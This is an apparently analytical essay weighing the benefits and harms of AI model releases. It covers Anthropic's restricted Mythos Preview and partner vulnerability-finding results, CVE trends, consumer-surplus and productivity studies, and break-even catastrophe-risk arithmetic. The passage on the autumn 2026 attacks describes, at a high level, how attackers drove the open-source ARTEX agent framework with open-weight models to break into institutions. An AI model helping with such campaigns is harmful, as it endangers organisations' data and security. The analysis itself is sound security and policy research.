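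A reviewer should judge the April and June releases separately. Few if any attackers got the model in April, so the main question is how much the partners gained. From June anyone could use a similar model, and how much it helped attackers depends on how well its safeguards worked.

### What the partners found

In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

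Outsiders cannot check this total yet, because publishing the details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of how accurate it is. In that scan, the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. If the partners relied on the model's own ratings, and those were equally accurate, about 6,200 of the 10,000 flaws were serious, which is still a lot.

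The public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities also shows a jump. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVE records (entries in that catalogue) at 21 organisations in the programme. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits Mythos Preview well, since many partners had already used it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. But this before-and-after comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed that spring could explain part of the jump.

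### The model or the money

One thing that changed was spending. Epoch AI points out that the partners got up to $100 million in credits as well as a new model, and that OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more money. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. We can split the increase into two parts:

increase in flaws found = increase in spending × increase in flaws found per dollar

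In May the count was 3.6 times the baseline, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from the new model without knowing what the organisations spent on finding flaws before and after April. If they doubled their spending, they found 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar. If they spent 3.6 times as much, the model may have been no better than their old tools. This calculation probably understates the model's contribution, because the first flaws are usually the easiest to find, so doubling the budget would find less than twice as many with the same tools.

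Whether to subtract the effect of the credits depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it would have kept the model private and given no credits, the flaws that the credits helped to find count in the release's favour. If it could have given the same credits for its older model, Claude Opus 4.6, only the new model's improvement per dollar over the older one counts. The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether defenders need early access to the strongest models or just more money.

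Results from two well-known programs point in opposite directions. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Opus had probably found some of the easy flaws already, which makes the result more impressive, but Mozilla may also have searched much harder the second time.

In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concludes that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. Lbath and colleagues note that by October the maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity, so curl probably still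 had plenty of flaws in the spring that a better tool could have found.

Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance at building exploits, though its seven-month lead over the trend has a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch is unsure how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and thinks its main advantages there are fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws are serious. This assessment seems right, and it supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. Defenders use exploits to prove that a flaw is real, but attackers cannot do without them, so the model improved most clearly at the skill attackers need most.

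### How many flaws got fixed

By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Lbath and colleagues collected later figures for several programmes, including some that are older than language models.

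| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | Few, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero (Google's human researchers), 2019–2021 | Few, selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz (automated testing) | Built into each project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| syzbot (automated testing of Linux) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
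| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Anthropic's two rows total 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or 12%. Maintainers fixed only about a quarter of syzbot's reports too, so low shares are not unique to AI. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the differences only to how programmes send their reports, because the flaws also differ in age and severity. Many of Anthropic's reports are recent, so its share should rise.

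Reporting more flaws than maintainers can fix could do harm. Anthropic follows the industry's convention of publishing a flaw about 90 days after its discovery. If the maintainer has not fixed it by then, attackers learn about a flaw they can still exploit.

Companies that scan their own code do much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws it found in Firefox, and Lbath and colleagues found that three vendors were releasing many times more fixes than before. So most of the protection from Project Glasswing has probably come from partners repairing their own software.

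### The surge in CVE records

The increase in reported flaws went far beyond Anthropic's partners. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records across all software between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

This does not mean that software got worse, because many of the flaws people found had been there for years. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. A new record also helps both sides, because defenders learn from it what to fix and attackers learn what to try on machines that nobody has updated.

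Only a small part of the surge can be traced directly to AI. An AI system is listed as the finder in 2,290 records from January to October 2026, compared with 268 from 2025. That rise is about 4% of the total increase. AI's true share is probably much higher, since most records list no tool. But the share of records listing an AI system stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, while the total rose sharply. If AI drove the surge, that share should have risen, unless people stopped mentioning AI as it became routine.

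Mythos Preview probably explains less of the rise in records than AI in general does. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Anthropic gave the model to about 200 organisations, so most of these finders cannot have had access to it and must have used other tools. However, records that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for records from third parties such as bug bounty programmes. This fits Project Glasswing's focus on the owners of code, though vendors could also scan their code with public models.

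### The time from disclosure to attack

If AI had helped attackers a lot, we might expect them to use newly disclosed flaws sooner. Lbath and colleagues tested this with the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, looking at those added within 90 days of their CVE record. The median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and between 24% and 30% of the flaws were in the catalogue on or before the day of the record, with no trend in either figure.

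This is reassuring about the spring, but the series ends with records from mid-July because the researchers had to wait to see whether attacks followed. It covers about 14 weeks after the partners got Mythos Preview, five weeks after the launch of Fable 5, and none of the period after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

The delay also measures only how quickly attackers exploit flaws, so the median would not change if they exploited twice as many at the same speed. And it covers only flaws with CVE records, which leaves out attacks that use a stolen password or a badly designed website.

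We can't infer from a flat series whether the restriction prevented attacks, just as we couldn't infer from the lack of visible misuse in 2019 whether OpenAI had needed to hold back GPT-2. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 2–3 months ahead of the trend at building exploits, and no catastrophe followed its launch. That is some evidence that a general release of Mythos Preview in April would not have caused one either, but Mythos Preview was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

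### The autumn attacks

On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the situation was much the same on November 3.

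Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A review of Mythos Preview published in early November would not have included this.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. That same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

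Part of the rise in attacks labelled as AI-assisted could come from better detection. For example, the FBI advises organisations to look for the word "artex" in their network traffic, and investigators who know such signs will recognise more attacks.

ARTEX is an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents through a simulated break-in, so that companies can test their security. Its developers released it in July 2026, and it works with whichever language model the user chooses (Vehent, 2026, *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*). Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The attackers had found web addresses that returned sensitive data, then tried one identifier after another to collect records in bulk. The security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX from files on the attackers' computers.

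CrowdStrike also found that a group linked to China had used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents at work, which are the right kind of evidence for identifying the attackers' model. However, the published accounts cite no confirmation from a government or victim.

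Mythos Preview is a poor explanation for these attacks. Vehent argues that the attackers used mid-tier open-weight models and exploited only known flaws, and the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new. We can't rule out that the attackers used other companies' hosted models. The NCSC says that attackers also buy access from illegal resellers, and *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) notes that the group linked to China used a second, unidentified commercial model. But nothing published so far shows that attackers used Mythos Preview or Fable 5.

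GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, which fits the timing better, but CrowdStrike identified a DeepSeek model. ARTEX itself fits best, since it came out two months before the rise and investigators found traces of it. It still needs a cheap and capable model to direct, but several open-weight models may be good enough. If so, no single model release caused the rise, because attackers could have used another model.

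Researchers could test this by running ARTEX with open-weight models of different ages against a copy of a company network that has ordinary weaknesses. If models from before April 2026 broke in as often as those from August, ARTEX was probably the important change. If only the newer models succeeded, the model releases mattered too.

The autumn attacks also don't show that Project Glasswing failed. Its partners repaired flaws in browsers, operating systems and other widely used software, but those repairs don't protect a company that leaves an old password active or a bank whose website lets users see other customers' records. The NCSC thinks established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

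### Separating the model, the money and the timing

Anthropic could still find out how much Mythos Preview itself contributed to defence. It would take 200 open-source projects as they stood on April 7, 2026, and randomly divide them into four groups of 50. Each group would get either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, with a budget of either $1,000 or $10,000 per project. Reviewers would then check the reported flaws without knowing which model had found them. Suppose they confirmed this many serious flaws in the average project:

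| | $1,000 budget | $10,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 9 |

A company that moved from Opus with the small budget to Mythos Preview with the large one would find 4.5 times as many flaws. The larger budget would account for a factor of 3, and the change of model for only 1.5. Timing could not affect the comparison, because every group would start with code from the same date. The researchers could also check how many of these flaws other people reported within the next six months, to see how much of the benefit was only finding flaws sooner. They would need to use the original models, since the training data for newer ones may include the fixes. The scans would cost $1.1 million, about 1% of the credits Anthropic promised.

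Existing records allow an easier but weaker comparison between the first 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, which had Mythos Preview in April and May, and those that joined in June, which did not have it in those months. If serious CVE records rose much more among the first 50 in April and May, generally growing interest in AI security cannot be the whole explanation. This difference-in-differences comparison would remove much of the effect of timing, but not the effect of the credits, which arrived with the model. The groups also differ, because the first 50 included more large software companies with strong security teams.

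The US government may have created another test. After the June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used its export control powers to order a halt to all access to both models. If access stopped for more than a few weeks, a reviewer could compare how many flaws the affected defenders found before, during and after the suspension. As with Italy's ban on ChatGPT, some defenders would have switched to other models, so the comparison would understate how much Anthropic's models had helped them.

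## How large are the benefits, and which belong to a particular release?

Most people use AI to look things up, get advice or write. About three quarters of American users pay nothing, so a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much its users gain. Surveys suggest that all chatbots together are worth about $183 billion a year to people in the United States. A typical release probably accounts for a few billion dollars of that at most, because most of its users already had a similar model and would soon have had a better one even without the release.

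### What people want for giving up chatbots

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Someone who would pay up to $30 for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $10. When a product is free, economists can ask users how much money they would accept to give it up.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a sum of money. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, offering each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The median is the offer that half of users would accept. To calculate the mean, the researchers estimated the share of users who would refuse each whole-dollar amount up to $500 and added up those shares. For example, if 30% would refuse $50, the fiftieth dollar adds 30 cents to the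 mean.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The March total is the mean of $124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months, or about $172 billion a year. Using the median of $11.40 instead gives about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for comparing users' total gains with, for example, fraud victims' total losses, because a total equals the mean times the number of people. The median is better for judging how much a typical user would miss chatbots, and a few extreme answers hardly affect it.

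The mean depends heavily on the 12% of people who refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute $60, almost half of the mean. If each would have wanted $1,000, the mean would be $184.50. But the offers were hypothetical, and someone who turns down an imaginary $500 might accept real cash. Respondents also considered giving up chatbots while everyone else kept them, so their answers include advantages over other people that would disappear if everyone lost access.

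An update in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the total value to users at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase in the total came from new users. Companies collect far less. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), OpenAI's worldwide revenue was running at $25 billion a year in February 2026, about two thirds of it from ChatGPT subscriptions.

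### Work, science and learning

Another way to measure benefits is to check whether people get more done. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, reviews dozens of studies whose results differ a lot.

| Participants | Design | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support agents at a US software company | Staggered rollout | 14–15% more problems solved per hour, and 30–35% more among the less experienced |
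| 1,174 adults in Argentina | Randomised trial of one business task | Higher scores, with about 75% of the gap between education levels gone |
| 640 small-business owners in Kenya | Five-month field experiment | No clear average change in revenue or profit |
| 16 experienced software developers | 246 tasks, randomly assigned with or without AI | Tasks took 19% longer |
| 25,000 workers in Denmark | Difference-in-differences on official records | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years |

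Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A support agent who solves problems faster may still wait for colleagues or spend the saved time on something else, so large gains on single tasks may not change pay or hours. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity in the previous three years.

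The software developers in the trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. METR, the AI evaluation group that ran the trial, later repeated it with newer tools. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) calculates a 6% speedup from the new data. METR (2026) thinks the true gain is probably larger than in early 2025 but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much larger, partly because cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour affected who took part. In a separate survey by METR (2026), technical workers thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

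In medicine, one of the best results comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under standard screening. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings (82 against 93), though chance could easily explain that difference. The trial used a specialised system for reading scans, so this benefit doesn't count in favour of releasing ChatGPT or Claude.

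Other scientific benefits are harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science, and notes that experiments to confirm AI's suggestions remain slow and expensive. A review written a year after a release will therefore miss some of its benefits. AI may also narrow the range of research. A study reported by WKMS (2026), an American public radio station, suggests that AI helps individual scientists but draws them towards problems that others have already explored. The study used existing research papers, so it cannot establish that AI caused the narrowing.

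The evidence on learning is less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin, whose trial Imas also reviews, had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who had it do the work, though the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems with good test scores did little for people in practice. In several, people completed tasks with AI but did not learn more. Because the cases are all failures, they can't show how common failure is, but they do show that finished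 homework is a poor measure of learning.

We can add to the $183 billion only the gains at work that go to employers or customers. Nearly half of the people in the March survey used chatbots for work, so the sums they wanted already include some of the value of the time they saved.

### From all chatbots to one release

The $183 billion is the value of having chatbots at all. To find the part that belongs to one release, we also need to know how much the new model added to what people already had, and how soon a substitute would have arrived, which is the delay *D* in the time-shift model:

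value of the release ≈ yearly surplus × share added × (months until a substitute ÷ 12)

If we assume that a model adds 5% and that a substitute arrives after four months, the release is worth $183 billion × 0.05 × 4/12 ≈ $3 billion to American users. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumed share added | Substitute after 2 months | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
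| 1% | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 5% | $1.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 20% | $6.1 billion | $12.2 billion | $36.6 billion |

In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) estimates that changes in the available models between July 2024 and July 2025 raised surplus per user by 38% to 54%. He used about 85,000 blind comparisons, in which people voted for the better of two answers from unnamed models. If ten releases had contributed equally, each would have added 3% to 4%, so 5% would be reasonable for a better-than-average release. The estimate leaves out people who started using chatbots because the models had improved, which biases it downward. There is also an upward bias, because the method credits each additional model with some value even if it is no better than the others.

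A randomised trial suggests that a smaller share of the benefit comes from newer models. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI. Having any model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by only 8%, and the quality of people's work did not improve with newer models. The 8% may be too high, because the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022 and so may include some of the benefit of having AI at all. But participants used a plain chat window with few tools, so the trial could miss much of the value of newer models that carry out long tasks on their own.

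Surveys like the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are too small to detect the benefit of a single release. If a release raised the mean value people put on AI tools by five percent, the gain would be about $6 a month, and with roughly 270 people at each of the seven offers, the mean could move that much by chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference between the values that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude put on these tools, which suggests that many people could switch without losing much.

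The best evidence on how long a model stays ahead comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a frontier model loses half its revenue share there within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. If a model's extra benefit also halves every 12 weeks, the total equals about 17 weeks of the full benefit (12 ÷ ln 2), which supports the assumption of four months.

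Four months is only a rough guide. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, but even they switch at different speeds for different uses. Models lost half their share of programming in nine weeks, but took seven months to lose half their share of role-play and lost none of their share of translation. Four months is also too short if the release led rivals to release their own models sooner.

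### Switchers and newcomers

The share of the benefits that a release adds depends on what its users had before. Suppose a new model is worth $100 a month to each of its 100 users. Ninety-five of them previously used a model worth $98 a month to each of them, and five used nothing. Together, the 95 switchers gain $190 a month and the five newcomers gain $500 a month.

Some releases seem to create new demand, while others mostly draw customers from existing models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its customers on OpenRouter mostly moved over from Claude 3.5, according to Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly in the same month without any visible fall in the use of comparable models, which Fradkin interprets as new demand. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) shows that the use of both open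 and closed models rose after R1 came out. Steady or rising use of other models is weaker evidence of new demand than it seems, because total use of OpenRouter roughly quintupled between January and April 2025. A rival's use could hold steady even if the new model took customers the rival would otherwise have gained.

A company could directly measure how much value a release adds. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four models and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random and sold the participant access at cost if the bid was high enough. The bid did not affect the price, so people had no reason to lie. If a company included its new model and the best existing one, the difference between the bids would show the value added by the release. The company would have to run the test while the older model was still available,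 but developers typically keep models running for 16 months.

The launch of ChatGPT needs a different calculation, because there was hardly any existing surplus for it to add 5% to. OpenAI's original plan implies that a popular chatbot would have arrived about 15 weeks later. If the public had then caught up at once, the launch would be worth only 15 weeks of early use. If 20 million American users each gained $10 a month (both figures are guesses), that is about $0.7 billion. If adoption had instead stayed 15 weeks behind ever since, the launch would be worth 15 weeks of surplus at the current rate, or about $50 billion. The higher figure is hard to believe, since much of the later growth probably depended on better models. Using it consistently also requires assuming that the harms of chatbots would have stayed 15 weeks behind.

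### Who gains and who loses

The mean value per user is 11 times the median, so a minority of users get most of the benefit. The median value is $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, while income makes little difference. These figures cover only the United States, although ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users worldwide by February 2026. People in poorer countries would give lower sums if asked the same question, even where they depend on chatbots just as much, because $50 is worth more to someone with little money.

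AI often helps beginners most at work, but not always. Among the Kenyan business owners, those already doing well improved by about 15%, while those struggling did 8–10% worse. Beginners may also find it harder to get hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. But Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Even if AI caused much of the later fall, nobody has traced it to a particular release.

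Some of a company's gains from AI come at other companies' expense. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) finds that AI raised sales in the online shops it examines, with no sign that it misled customers, who returned 11.4% fewer orders when AI wrote the marketing messages. But some of those sales may have come from competing shops. AI developers also take customers from each other. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rivals' losses are about three quarters as large as the benefit buyers get without paying for it, so an improved model is worth more to society as a whole than to its developer. Their estimate leaves out misuse and any danger from a faster AI race.

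The surveys miss the many people who benefit from a release without using the model, such as everyone who installs a browser that Mythos Preview helped to fix. Readers of books may also benefit. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They still estimate that readers could eventually gain 25–50% more surplus, because people can ignore the bad books and read the additional good ones. But established authors now compete with three times as many new titles.

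## Can the effects be added into one verdict?

To say whether a release did net harm, a reviewer has to measure saved hours, stolen money and a slightly earlier arrival of advanced AI in the same unit. This can work, and a US government agency once did it to evaluate twenty years of air pollution policy. For ChatGPT, the effects we can roughly value in money add up to a gain. But a tiny rise in the risk of an AI catastrophe would turn that gain into a loss, and nobody can measure a change that small.

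### The Clean Air Act study

In 1990 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compare the benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law. *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, which EPA published in 1997, compares what happened with a modelled scenario in which pollution rules stayed as they were in 1970.

EPA took companies' spending on pollution control from government surveys and used a model of the economy to estimate what industry would have produced without that spending. It used other models to estimate the emissions from that production and the resulting air quality. EPA then used published health studies to estimate the extra illnesses and deaths, and assigned a dollar value to each, including $4.8 million per death. According to EPA's summary of the study, 205,000 more people would have died early by 1990 without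 the law. EPA estimated the law's benefits over the twenty years at $22.2 trillion in 1990 dollars, with a range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion, against direct costs of $0.5 trillion.

EPA could do this because monitors had recorded air quality for two decades, health studies linked dirty air to deaths, and surveys had recorded the costs. EPA could also have made large mistakes and still reached the right verdict, because even the lowest estimate of the benefits was more than ten times the cost. For example, its outside reviewers wanted a version that valued years of life instead of lives, because older people are more vulnerable to pollution. That cut the central estimate of the benefits to $14.3 trillion, which was still far above the cost.

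AI releases lack most of these advantages. No network of monitors records how much fraud people commit with chatbots, and no study has estimated how many more victims result from a million more users. The margin between benefits and harms is also much less safe, as the ledger for ChatGPT will show.

Even EPA did not solve the problem of replaceability. It acknowledged that states might have passed equally strict rules on their own, in which case the federal law's benefits and costs would both be zero. To avoid "endless speculation", it assumed that nobody would have added controls after 1970. The equivalent assumption for ChatGPT would be that no other company would ever have released a chatbot.

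*Clearing the Air* (Crandall, Rueter and Steger, 1996) criticized this part of an earlier draft. About 90% of the estimated benefits came from reducing airborne particles. Before the law, power stations had been cutting their particle emissions per unit of electricity by 6% a year, but EPA assumed that without the law these would have risen by 1% a year. If the old trend had continued, emissions without the law would have been nearly 75% lower than EPA assumed. This is a serious objection to the size of the estimate, but it casts less doubt on whether the benefits exceeded the costs, because the estimated margin was wide.

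Crandall and colleagues also objected that some policies may not be worth their cost even if total benefits exceed total costs. In their example, clean-air policies bring $300 billion of benefits at a cost of $150 billion, but the first $250 billion of benefits cost only $10 billion, so the last $50 billion cost $140 billion. This objection matters even if EPA's total was right, although a reply published by the Cato Institute called it inconsistent to doubt that the benefits exceeded the costs while also complaining that the country could have done better. Similarly, chatbots as a whole can be worth a great deal even if a particular release was not a good idea.

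Economists have since become more cautious about such totals. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than three dozen studies of individual rules and concluded that comparing the law's total benefits and costs was "beyond present capabilities". Of its five authors, Richard Morgenstern had helped direct the 1997 study at EPA, and Maureen Cropper had served on the panel that reviewed it. If they doubt that the effects of a law with fifty years of data can be totaled, we should have much less confidence in a total for a chatbot.

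### A ledger for ChatGPT

We can still try to add up the effects, again comparing the actual release with OpenAI's original plan, which would have delayed the first popular chatbot by about 15 weeks. Each column of the ledger uses a different assumption about how quickly the public would have caught up, for both benefits and harms. The dollar figures are for the United States.

| Channel | Public catches up at once | Public stays 15 weeks behind | Evidence |
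|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to users | +$0.7 billion | +$50 billion | Weak: surveys of later users, guesses about early ones |
| Misuse (fraud only) | −$0.03 billion to 0 | −$0.6 billion to 0 | Very weak: nobody has shown how much fraud AI caused |
| Harm to users (suicide only) | −$0.06 billion to +$0.06 billion | −$0.3 billion to +$0.3 billion | None: an assumed effect of up to 1% either way |
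| Diffusion | Included in the other rows | Included in the other rows | Good that rivals reacted, weak on how much |
| Acceleration | 1–16 weeks | 1–16 weeks | Very weak: two people's judgement |

The fraud figures assume that AI caused up to 1% of reported losses in early 2023 and up to 10% by 2025. The 2025 share is more than twice what the FBI links to AI. The suicide figures assume 10 deaths a year per 100,000 users and a value of $10 million per death. Diffusion has no separate figure because the rows for benefits and misuse already cover all chatbots, including the ones rivals built after seeing ChatGPT.

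If we exclude acceleration, the release's benefits exceed its harms by about $0.7 billion in one column and $50 billion in the other. These totals leave out users in other countries, students who learned less, programmers who found fewer public answers on Stack Overflow, and anyone who lost work. Some of these losses could be larger than the losses from fraud. Still, if the release did as much harm as its critics fear, most of that harm must be in the last row.

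### The value of a week

To complete the ledger, we need to know how much each week of acceleration changes the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody knows, but we can calculate how large the change would have to be to cancel the benefits:

break-even risk per week = net benefit ÷ (weeks of acceleration × cost of the catastrophe)

Suppose the net benefit is $10 billion, the release brought advanced AI forward by four weeks, and we put the cost of a catastrophe that kills everyone at $1,000 trillion. The break-even increase in risk is then $10 billion ÷ (4 × $1,000 trillion), or 0.00025 percentage points per week. If each week of acceleration added more risk than that, the release did net harm.

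That is about 0.013 percentage points a year. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but one thinks an extra year of preparation would cut it to 9.99% and the other thinks 9.98%. The first should conclude that the release did more good than harm, and the second should conclude the opposite. Many people who worry about AI think an extra year would help far more. If an extra year would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the four weeks cost about $770 billion, or 77 times the benefit.

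The $1,000 trillion is also a low value for a catastrophe of this kind, since it comes to $125,000 for each of 8 billion people. At the EPA's $4.8 million per death, the break-even would be about 38 times lower.

We could not determine from any outcome data whether a release's risk of catastrophe was above or below the break-even level. Over four weeks, the break-even risk is 1 in 100,000. To rule out a risk of that size with 95% confidence, we would need to see about 300,000 similar releases without a catastrophe, and that would be enough only if nothing else could cause one. If the background risk is 10%, we would have to distinguish 10% from 10.001%, which would take billions of worlds with the release and billions without it. We have only one world, and anyone able to review the data is in a world where the catastrophe has not happened.

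The added risk could also be negative. If ChatGPT alarmed people early enough to give them more preparation time than the acceleration took away, the last row belongs among the benefits. A reviewer therefore doesn't know whether this row is a harm or a benefit, let alone how large it is.

### Is faster progress a benefit?

The break-even calculation counts earlier arrival of advanced AI only as a risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delay also costs lives, because about 170,000 people die every day and AI far more capable than people might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares developing such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

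In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without such AI and 1,400 years with it, because everyone would then keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years of life, that limit falls to 33%.

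Bringing such cures forward by four weeks could save up to 4.8 million people. Valued at $125,000 each, those lives are worth about $600 billion, 60 times the $10 billion benefit. The break-even rises to about 0.015 percentage points per week, or 0.8 points a year, which is roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year. Someone who thinks a year of preparation would cut the risk from 10% to 9% would still conclude, narrowly, that the release did net harm.

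Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and including them brings the break-even back down. He leaves that for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a defender of the approach describes the interests of existing people as only one part of a more plausible view.

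The model also doesn't account for who bears the risk. By its measure, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would be acceptable, since that averages 42 years each, slightly more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But rejecting the 97% figure doesn't mean that delay does no harm. A reviewer who counts acceleration only as a harm, or only as a benefit, has taken a side in this dispute.

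### Greenblatt's sum for open weights

The same difficulty appears in Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for a different kind of release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models with open weights would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than offering only hosted versions with good safeguards. He values each death at $1 million to $10 million, to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that open weights bring other benefits that large, since they would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% over what hosted models achieve.

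The tenfold range comes entirely from the value per death. Greenblatt gives no range for the 100,000 deaths, although he calls that figure very uncertain. It is based mainly on a rise of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000. To reach 100,000, the rise would have to be about 0.3 percentage points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier.

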